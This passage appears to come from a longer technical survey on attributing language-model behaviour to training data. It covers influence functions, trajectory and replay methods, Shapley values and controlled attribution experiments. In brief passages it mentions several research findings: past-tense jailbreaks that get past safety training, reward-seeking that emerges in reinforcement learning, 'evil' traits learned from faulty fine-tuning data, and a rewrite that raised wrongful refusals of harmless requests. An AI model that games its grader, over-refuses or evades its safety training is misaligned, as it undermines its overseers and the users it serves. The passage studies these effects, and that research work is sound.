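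Many engineers doubt that tracing a model's behaviour back to its training is worth the effort, because they think experiments, benchmarks and later corrections are enough as long as models keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach has worked, but object that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. They cite the image generator DALL-E 2, which produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Changing the prompt x changed the pictures but left the cause in the weights θ. The example doesn't show that better training would have been a practical alternative, and Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method reliably produces a chosen proportion of women in pictures of a profession.

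Thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to study random processes, which is one reply to the objection that neural networks are too complex or too random for a theory. This is a good reply if the theory is about how often training produces a behaviour, but it is less useful for explaining why a single run turned out as it did.

Others expect AI systems to take over the research and think people need not follow it as long as the models improve. Biderman and colleagues argue that this confuses optimisation with understanding, since a research process that nobody understands only produces more models that nobody understands. This is a good objection to automated research that reports only better scores. But AI systems could also run many of the retraining experiments that origin explanations require, and present the results in a form that people can check.

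The last group of critics works on safety and considers it impractical to wait for theory while companies are releasing models. Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term measures are often necessary, but add that many recurring failures, such as prompts that get around a model's safety training, result directly from relying on later fixes. The studies they cite show that these fixes are fragile. For instance, users have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. But only a comparison could show whether safer pretraining would hold up better.

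Saphra makes a narrower case and grants that some claims need no history. Even in ancient times, she writes, people could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood. Researchers can likewise establish from a finished model that a certain neuron is active when a certain property is present. But they need the training history to claim that the neuron is there *because* it detects that property.

### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

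Reinforcement learning makes that last kind of claim especially risky, because it can strengthen a habit that contributes nothing to the reward. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a mathematics problem and gets 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Four of the answers begin by restating the question:

| | Answers | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
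| Don't restate it | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |

Answers that restate the question score above their group's average, so training makes restating more common. Restating may help the model solve the problem. Or the model may have picked up a careful style from earlier training that includes both restating questions and checking sums, and only the checking helps. The finished model restates questions in either case. A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities by adding or removing the restatement in otherwise similar answers and seeing whether the success rate changes.

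In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures behind these changes, and they checked it in experiments with several training set-ups and models. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and Apollo Research hopes that measurements will give people a common way to test them. The aim is to find what makes undesirable traits more common, so that developers can change the cause instead of correcting the finished model.

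One of those traits is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well and not only about the task. *Physics of RL*, a separate analysis based on a simple mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A plausible reason is that a habit suited to one kind of task helps only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. The boundary between conditions where it dominates and conditions where it doesn't is almost a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. To test the idea on language models, researchers could train them on narrower and wider ranges of tasks, with several seeds for each, and count how many become reward-seekers.

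## Crediting an output to training examples

Testing an origin explanation means changing the training data, retraining and comparing the two models. **Training data attribution** estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out that methods such as LIME explain a prediction in terms of the model, and asked how to explain "where the model came from". They approached this by asking how the prediction would change if the training data did not include a given example.

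To answer it, an investigator first has to express the behaviour as a number, such as the probability of a certain answer. Call this number m(θ). The **leave-one-out effect** of an example z is then

**m(θ without z) − m(θ)**

where "θ without z" means the weights after retraining on all the other examples. Measuring this directly takes at least one training run per example, and usually many more because of chance. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment on just 50 examples. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, which came to 2,550 runs. Since a single pretraining run can take weeks, nobody will do this for a large language model.

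### Estimating a removal without retraining

An **influence function** approximates the leave-one-out effect using only the finished weights and the training data. Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest possible total loss, where the total loss is the sum of the penalties on all the examples. The formula then follows in four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of z's own loss, **g**. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Without z, the remaining gradients add up to −g, so the weights are no longer at a minimum.
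2. Calculate the curvature of the total loss, **H**, which is called the Hessian. It gives the rate at which the total gradient changes as the weights move. If the weights move by Δ, the total gradient changes by about HΔ.
3. Find the move that restores the balance. This requires HΔ = g, so Δ = H⁻¹g.
4. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour, **∇m**, to convert the change in the weights into a change in the behaviour.

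The result is

**predicted change in m = ∇m · H⁻¹g**

An example therefore has a large estimated influence if the model fits it poorly, which makes g large, and if the other examples do little to constrain the weights. Koh and Liang describe the curvature as the other examples' "resistance" to removing the example.

Dataset B, {(1, 0), (2, 5)}, from the earlier regression example is small enough to check by hand. The model is y = θx, and training gives θ = 2. With a loss of ½(θx − y)², each point has a gradient of x(θx − y) and a curvature of x², so the total curvature is 1 + 4 = 5.

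| Point removed | Gradient at θ = 2 | Gradient ÷ 5 | θ from the formula | θ from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 × (2 − 0) = 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| (2, 5) | 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

If the behaviour is the prediction at x = 3, its gradient is 3. The formula then predicts a change of +1.2 for removing (1, 0) and −1.2 for removing (2, 5). Retraining without each point gives actual changes of +1.5 and −6. The formula assigns the two points effects of equal size, but removing (2, 5) changes the prediction four times as much as removing (1, 0).

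The estimate for (2, 5) fails because the formula divides by 5, the curvature of the complete dataset, and (2, 5) supplies 4 of that 5. Without that point, the curvature is only 1, and −2 ÷ 1 gives the correct shift of −2. The formula does better on (1, 0) because removing that point leaves a curvature of 4, which is close to 5, and the correct shift is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

Removing (2, 5) gradually also shows the problem. If its loss has weight w, training gives θ = 10w / (1 + 4w). At w = 1 the slope of this curve is 0.4, which the formula uses. Lowering w to 0.9 gives θ = 1.957, very close to the formula's 1.96. But the curve gets steeper as w falls, reaching a slope of 10 at w = 0, while the formula uses the initial slope all the way to complete removal.

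Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing each estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's *leverage*. In this regression, leverage is the share of the curvature that the example supplies, so h is 0.2 for (1, 0) and 0.8 for (2, 5). The corrected shifts, 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and −0.4 ÷ 0.2 = −2, are exactly right. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on simple classifiers for images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The ordinary formula typically underestimated the effects, while the corrected one came close to retraining. The two formulas differed little when examples far outnumbered weights, since no single example then supplies much of the curvature. In one test, the researchers added a wrongly labelled picture of a car to the training set. The ordinary formula underestimated the damage, so someone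 using it to look for sabotaged data could have missed the picture.

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train neural networks that far. The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. Instead of writing it out, Koh and Liang estimate H⁻¹∇m once for the behaviour in question, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, which has a single minimum, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

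An influence calculation can agree poorly with retraining and still be accurate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes earlier research by Bae and colleagues, who showed that influence calculations for neural networks can track a different quantity from the leave-one-out effect. That quantity is still meaningful, but it misleads anyone who reads it as the effect of removing an example.

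### The choices behind an influence score

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that many disagreements between attribution methods have this cause. Each method involves three choices:

- the **behaviour** to measure;
- the **intervention** on the training example, such as removing it or giving it slightly more weight;
- the **training process** that turns the intervention into a new model, such as full retraining or one extra step.

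Changing any of these changes the question. In the regression example, 0.4 is exactly how fast θ changes as (2, 5) begins to lose weight, and is inaccurate only as an estimate of how much θ changes when the point is removed.

To show that this matters even without approximation errors, Li and colleagues used a classifier of clothing pictures simple enough for them to calculate the relevant effects accurately. For each test picture, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by influence. They changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

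| Choice changed | Comparison | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss on the test picture, or the raw score of its class | 0.41 |
| Behaviour | Loss on the test picture, or its class's lead over the strongest rival | 0.75 |
| Intervention | Removing the example, or giving it a tiny amount of extra weight | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removing the example, or giving it much more weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | One extra training step, or five | 0.96 |
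| Training process | One extra training step, or moving to the new minimum | 0.04 |

A τ of 0.04 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But the ranking stayed exactly the same when Li and colleagues replaced the loss with a measure that always improves when the loss does.

The framework also makes the main methods easier to compare. Li and colleagues use it to classify leave-one-out retraining, influence functions and trajectory methods, and it extends naturally to random-subset retraining and replay:

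| Method | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Remove the example | Retrain |
| Influence function | Change its weight very slightly | Move to the nearest new minimum |
| Trajectory methods | Change its weight | Add up its effects at points along the run |
| Random-subset retraining | Remove many examples at random | Retrain on each subset |
| Replay | Change its weight very slightly | Repeat the same run, with the same starting weights and data order |

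The table leaves out the behaviour because the user can choose it separately. Most methods use the loss on a test example by default, which can be a poor choice. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong, then used attribution to look for the wrong labels. When they used the loss as the behaviour, 54% of the examples that a trajectory method ranked in the most suspicious tenth were mislabelled. This rose to 83% when they used the raw score of the correct class instead. The same switch lowered the figure for an influence-function method from 65% to 49%.

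### Following the steps of a run

Influence functions start from the final weights, while trajectory methods use the training steps that produced them, usually through saved checkpoints. TracIn, a well-known trajectory method, takes the dot product of the gradient of a training example's loss and the gradient of the behaviour at each checkpoint, then multiplies it by the learning rate. The example's score is the sum of these values across checkpoints.

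Suppose the regression model starts at θ = 0, has a learning rate of 0.1 and sees each point of Dataset B once, beginning with (2, 5):

- **(2, 5)** has a gradient of 2 × (0 − 5) = −10, so θ rises from 0 to 1 and the prediction at x = 3 rises from 0 to 3.
- **(1, 0)** has a gradient of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so θ falls from 1 to 0.9 and the prediction falls from 3 to 2.7.

Adding up the effects step by step gives (2, 5) a credit of 3 and (1, 0) a credit of −0.3, which sum to the final prediction of 2.7. But if (2, 5) had been missing, θ would still have been 0 when (1, 0) arrived, so the gradient of (1, 0) and the final prediction would both have been 0. Removing (2, 5) therefore lowers the prediction by 2.7, not 3. The simple sum leaves out that the downward correction happened only because (2, 5) had first pushed θ up. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the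 learning rate and the length of the run as the factors that govern one main kind of error in trajectory methods.

Replay accounts for these knock-on effects. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the model's starting weights and the data order, then works backwards from the finished model, calculating at each step how a small change in an example's weight would have affected all the later steps. In the two-step run, if (2, 5) has a weight of w, θ is w after the first step and 0.9w after the second. The slope is 0.9, so the point gets a credit of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, which exactly matches the result of removing it.

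When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of an image classifier's training images, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for MAGIC, compared with 0.25 for the best alternatives. Predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because MAGIC extends an initial slope in a straight line. In practice, explaining each behaviour with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Two leading approximate methods were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single prediction of the image classifier, but their running time hardly rises as the number of predictions grows.

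Long runs are a bigger obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million weights as it learned arithmetic. The estimated effects grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through the run. Over 30,518 steps, that is a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but these predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the predictions correlated at 0.86 or higher with the results of retraining from the same checkpoint. Replay can therefore show how examples from a short part of training affected a model, but it cannot yet do this reliably for an entire long run.

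### What one run owes to an example and what runs owe on average

Reversing the order of the examples in the two-step run changes the result. If (1, 0) comes first, θ is still 0, so the gradient is 0 and θ does not change. Then (2, 5) moves θ to 1, and the final prediction is 3. In this order (1, 0) has no effect on the prediction, while in the original order it lowered the prediction by 0.3. If both orders are equally likely, its average effect is −0.15, which is not its effect in either run.

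Biderman and colleagues note that researchers often confuse these two kinds of attribution. They add that data from late in training tends to have more influence, so an example's effect depends partly on where shuffling put it. An explanation of a deployed model's answer has to be about the run that produced the model, while a developer choosing data for the next model needs the average effect across runs.

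Retraining on random subsets estimates a training example's average effect on an output. *Datamodels* (2022) trains many models, each on a random part of the data, and records how each one responds to the same test input. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the response from which examples were present. This resembles LIME, except that it deletes training examples instead of words and trains a new model each time. The formula can then predict the response for other selections of data without further training.

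For a method that predicts the result of a fresh run, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error into two parts:

**expected squared error = (estimate − average result)² + variance between runs**

A better method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the training examples makes the second part zero. Researchers could also get the average by repeating a perfect replay method over many seeds, but they could not work out what happened in a single run from the average alone.

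Holding the training run fixed also requires deciding what removing an example means. If every later example moved up one place, all the following batches would change. The *LoRIF* experiment left a gap instead, so a batch of eight became a batch of seven and the other batches stayed the same.

Averaging over retrained models can hide a training example's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying how an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In a small regression task, removing one point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made predictions vary far more between retrained models. A method that measures only averages would rate the second point as fairly unimportant, even though its presence made the outcome predictable.

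Lee and colleagues divided the training text into blocks of 512 tokens and ranked the same blocks by influence in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms. The rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns for whole types of data were much more stable. Across runs, worked examples and simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. If this holds for larger models, a claim that a particular document caused a behaviour will usually apply only to a single run, though claims about a kind of document may hold across runs of the same training recipe.

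### When either of two copies is enough

Deleting one copy of a famous poem from the training data may not change a model's output, because other copies remain. In the simplest case, two web pages state the same obscure fact, and either would be enough for the model to learn it. Each page then has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though together they cause the output. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and a standard example is two assassins who fire fatal shots at the same moment.

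The problem is likely to be common in web data, where pages repeat each other, and it can affect an entire dataset. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, illustrate this with a classifier that labels a new point by a vote among the five most similar training points. Only three training points had any leave-one-out effect, and those effects became zero when the researchers added a copy of every point. Examples that are similar but not identical can cause the same problem. In a toy dataset from *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), the points formed clusters, and the only point with a leave-one-out effect was the one with no neighbour in its cluster. As *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains, removing an example takes away only what is unique to it, and whatever it shares with other examples stays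 in the data.

Influence functions have the same weakness because they approximate the same effect. Both points of Dataset A, {(1, 2), (2, 4)}, lie exactly on the fitted line, so their gradients are zero and the formula gives each an influence of zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, similarly, the gradient for a token in a language model shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for it approaches 1. If a model has learned a fact thoroughly from many pages, the gradient from each page may therefore be small. In the paper's tests, restating a fact in more documents made it harder for gradient-based methods to find those documents.

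### Removing groups

The direct remedy is to remove all the copies at once and retrain. This takes no more runs than removing one example, but the investigator has to know which examples belong together. A dataset of a million examples has about 500 billion pairs and 2 to the power of a million groups of all sizes, so the investigator can't try them all. The group should also be as small as possible, because removing the whole dataset would eliminate every learned behaviour without showing where a particular one came from.

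Lee and colleagues removed groups of training data defined by format. The data presented arithmetic as worked examples, simple facts, descriptions in words and computer code. The model solved 148 of 200 test problems after losing a random selection of training blocks, but none after losing the same number of blocks of worked examples. It solved 139 when the code was removed instead, and about 144 when the descriptions were. The code and the descriptions may still have taught the model something, because they contained the same kinds of calculation as each other and as the worked examples, so one format may have made up for the loss of another. Only removing several formats together could show this. The worked examples also had the same layout as the test, so it is hard to tell how much of their effect came from the arithmetic.

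Adding up individual influence scores takes less compute than retraining, but the sum is misleading when examples are similar. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the sum overstates the benefit of adding near-copies, since the second copy adds little. It also understates the effect of removing them all, since each score estimates the effect of removing one copy while the others remain. Heo and colleagues therefore add a term for every pair of examples in the group, which is large when both would push the behaviour in the same direction. On six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected sum matched the results of retraining much better than the simple sum did.

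The correction doesn't fix the estimate for Dataset A, however. The pair terms are also computed from the examples' gradients at the finished weights, and those gradients are zero. The estimated effect of removing both points is therefore still zero, although removing them would leave the model with no data.

### Dividing the credit

Shapley values, which SHAP uses to divide credit among the features of an input, can also divide it among training examples. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) proposed this as a fair way to value people's data. The formula is the same average over orders of joining, but the players are training examples, and v(S) is the result of training on only those in S.

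For two pages that state the same fact, whichever joins first adds the whole fact and the other adds nothing. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½. The regression datasets can be treated in the same way if we assume that a model with no data predicts 0. The credits below are for the prediction of 6 at x = 3, and a positive number means that the point raised the prediction:

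| Dataset | Point | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| A | (2, 4) | 0 | 3 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| B | (2, 5) | 6 | 6.75 |

The Shapley values add up to 6 for both datasets. The leave-one-out credits add up to 0 for A and 4.5 for B.

Each page's share shrinks as more pages state the fact. With ten pages, each gets 0.1, so a widely repeated fact can look less important, page by page, than a trivial one that appears only once. Zhang and colleagues prefer a related measure, the Banzhaf value, which averages what an example adds to every possible subset of the other examples, weighting all subsets equally. It also gives two pages ½ each, but it gives ten pages only 1/512 each, because a page adds something only to the one subset that contains none of the others. Banzhaf values are less sensitive to irrelevant data, but here the ten pages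 together get credit for only about 2% of the fact.

Calculating either kind of value exactly is impractical for most models. A dataset of *n* examples has 2ⁿ subsets, and each requires its own training run. For 1,000 patients' records, that is about 10³⁰¹ runs. Ghorbani and Zou instead add the examples one by one in randomly sampled orders, stopping once further additions hardly change the result. This still requires training a great many models. Fast exact methods exist for special cases. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) presents one that relies on the simple way nearest-neighbour classifiers use their data.

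Treating whole sources of data as the players takes less computation. Ghorbani and Zou did this with patient data from 22 British health centres. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its data tended to make the predictions worse. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham, patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this explains the centre's negative value.

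A Shapley value is harder to interpret as an explanation than as a payment. Dataset A's value of 3 is an average over imaginary training runs, many of them on far less data than the real one, and no single experiment on Dataset A would change the prediction by that amount. The value also depends on the rule that the order in which datasets are added should not matter. That rule is reasonable for paying two people who supplied the same information. For finding out where a model learned a fact, it is more informative to know that the model keeps the fact when either of the two pages that state it is removed, and loses it when both are. Neither approach can be used to assign credit or blame to data that the developers never included.

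## Controlled tests of training data attribution

An attribution score predicts what would happen if someone changed the training data and retrained the model. Hardly anyone can check this prediction for a large model, so researchers test attribution methods on smaller models, where they can control which training data causes a behaviour.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They studied four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, using the same steps throughout:

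1. Find the training sentences that contain the pattern or fact and set them aside.
2. Train one model on the full text and another without those sentences. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
3. Compute influence scores for the full model on these questions, and check whether the sentences set aside rank highest.

A grammar question is a pair of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model answers correctly if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. To isolate the pattern, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. The last column below gives the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that contained the pattern or fact, for the best of three approximations to the influence formula.

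| Pattern or fact | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a mixed collection | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
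| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Guessing scores 50% on grammar but about 0.1% or less on facts, where a model has to rank the right answer above all the others in three different wordings.

The results for grammar are fairly encouraging. Many highly ranked sentences that lacked the pattern were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but links "boy" to a masculine one. However, BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query and needs much less computation, found the reflexive sentences perfectly. Presumably, searching for a word like "himself" is enough because the two versions differ only in that word. BM25 tied with the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse on everything else.

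The subtraction also requires a matching wrong version, which an investigator often won't have. Without it, the rankings stayed similar for facts and for the "there" and "which" patterns, but the method no longer worked well for the other two.

The results for facts are harder to interpret. The researchers had removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one, but accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points. The full Wikipedia model answered about 660 of the 3,221 facts correctly. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong and about 400 right, but it also got about 160 right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains came from removing competing answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for instance, "Prague" could become the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech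 Republic. Some of the changes may be chance, since the two models were trained on their data in different orders and the researchers used only one seed.

The kept facts could have come from sentences that the filter missed, or from general patterns about which answers are likely. The removed sentences seem to have mattered for the 261 lost facts, yet only 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for these facts mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% of these sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of the fragments mentioned a name from the fact. They probably ranked highly because the method used to scale the scores favours very short texts.

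### Stating a fact and teaching it

These results require a distinction between stating a fact and teaching it to the model. A training example *states* a fact if a reader could learn the fact from it. It *taught* the model the fact if the model would not have learned it without that example, or without the group of similar examples it belongs to.

A test of an influence method may check whether it finds training text that states a fact, but that text may not be what taught the model the fact. One more page saying that Paris is the capital of France probably teaches the model nothing, while a thousand sentences about life in Paris may help make "Paris" a likely answer to questions about France, even if none of them states the fact. If the method ranks one of those sentences above the page, the test will count this as an error. Only retraining the model can show whether the method was in fact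 right about what taught it.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested influence rankings by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers ranked all the training sentences by influence and examined the top 60,000. Sentences that showed the pattern were more common there than in the whole collection, but most of the top 60,000 were indirect evidence, meaning they did not show it. Removing the most influential indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random ones. So sentences that never show a pattern can help teach it, and shared words do not explain which ones do.

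Another approach is to test attribution on facts that a model could only have learned from documents stating them. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Even so, most gradient-based methods did badly. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents recovered by TRAK, a well-known method, fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

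Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way a token's gradient shrinks as the model becomes sure of the token. The usual penalty has this problem, but another measure, the negative log-odds −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], avoids it:

**gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds**

When a model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient, and averaging over a whole document reduces the token's contribution further. Using log-odds and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

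The log-odds correction also helped in a retraining test on a separate set of facts. When Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, accuracy dropped by 40% with the correction and 8% without it. For EK-FAC, a more careful approximation of the influence formula, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. These results are averages over eight retraining seeds, which makes them among the firmer evidence in favour of attribution. They also show that a method can perform poorly because of a correctable choice of what to measure.

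The choice of attribution method matters because different methods select different training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 7 models and 5 tasks in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately. Agreement between methods that used different kinds of information was low and depended on the task.

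### Planting a behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, which makes the cause of a behaviour harder to find. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour so that its cause would be known. A short round of fine-tuning first taught a 1.5-billion-weight model to link the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then ran for 1,000 steps. During the first 200, about half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". The attribution method's task was to find the responses that had received the bonus.

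Those responses strengthened the behaviour. In an earlier, very similar set-up, Nautiyal retrained the model without them, and the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of random responses had no effect on any seed.

Nautiyal tested attribution at the level of steps, responses and tokens. The step scores below are the share of the highest-ranked responses that had received the bonus. The response scores are the chance that a response containing "QZXBT" ranks above one without it, after adjusting for fluency. The token scores measure how closely the gradient of "QZXBT" aligns with a target gradient.

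| Level | Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Best targeted method | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Steps | Gradient size alone | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Responses | Gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Responses | Gradient size alone | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Tokens | Target from real responses | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Tokens | Target from a made-up reply | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0 |

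The targeted methods ranked training steps well, but their results are unimpressive compared with ranking by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour. Training favours a response only if it scores above its group's average, so when all four responses to a prompt get the same score, the group leaves the weights unchanged. The planted bonus made scores differ, so the steps that contained it had large gradients. Ranking by size therefore finds the steps in which the model learned something, regardless of what it learned. Among the early steps that did change the weights, every method was close to chance. No method could have ranked these steps much better, because all the responses in a step shared a single gradient.

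Scoring each response separately removes that obstacle but introduces another. By the checkpoint that Nautiyal examined, 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so responses without it were unusual. The probability the model assigned to a response predicted whether it contained "QZXBT" at least as well as the gradient methods did. After Nautiyal adjusted for this, direction worked on seeds 1 and 2, and size worked on seeds 0 and 2. But the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, too close to chance to count, on a fresh set of responses from the same seed-1 model. Testing only seed 1 on the original responses would therefore have suggested that direction worked.

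The token-level signal appeared on all three seeds, but only when the target came from places where the model had written "QZXBT". It disappeared in the gradient of a whole response, where a few relevant tokens are combined with many others. This fits the finding of Yu and colleagues that averaging over a document hides the evidence. However, "QZXBT" is a single odd word that anyone could find with a text search. Nautiyal leaves open whether the signal would also appear for a behaviour spread across a whole response, such as flattery.

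### Changing the examples ranked highest

A developer may care more about whether acting on a ranking changes the model than about whether the ranking is correct. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on abstention and selected either the 2.5% predicted to encourage it most or the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the prompts, and retrained with the data in the same order.

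Deleting and doubling training examples correspond most closely to what an influence score predicts, but their effects were weak, unstable and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights did not help. Rewriting the examples' responses worked much better. Replacing them with refusals to answer made the model abstain more, and replacing them with answers made it abstain less. These shifts were larger than those from rewriting random examples, so the ranking contained useful information.

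Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they used one of the models to study refusals of harmful requests. Rewriting the most positively influential examples as refusals raised the score on one safety test from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 0.80. However, the targeted rewrite also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.52 to 0.25.

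Rewriting responses is useful to developers but gives only weak evidence of where a behaviour came from. A rewritten response is new training data, so its effect shows that the prompt is a good place to teach abstention, but not that the original response caused the model's behaviour. Deletion's failure to change the behaviour is also ambiguous, because the ranking may have been wrong or the remaining examples may have had the same effect as the deleted ones.

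Deletion has worked better in other settings. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each training example affects activity along a direction in the model's activations that represents a general trait, such as "evil". Standard influence scores instead estimate each example's effect on the probability of one particular output, so they are often higher for examples that share incidental topics with that output.

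For the main test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on four datasets, each half harmless and half faulty. The faults included bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. Training on such faults can make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of the training. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the "evil" score on every dataset, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset.

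A simpler version skips gradients and measures only how strongly each example activates the chosen direction. It was about 20 times as fast and did well when the faulty examples resembled the behaviour, as with bad medical advice, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. It can find examples that express a trait, but those are not always the examples that caused the model to learn it. For instance, a wrong sum does not look evil, so a filter for evil-looking text misses it, even if training on wrong sums makes the model worse.

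On ordinary data, what an example expresses and what it teaches a model may match often enough for the shortcut to be useful. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OASST1, a public collection of human-written assistant conversations. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. When trained on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 on instruction-following and 0.8 on "evil". The harm was small even with the full dataset, but getting the same ability from a twentieth of the data is still useful.

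### When no example shows the behaviour

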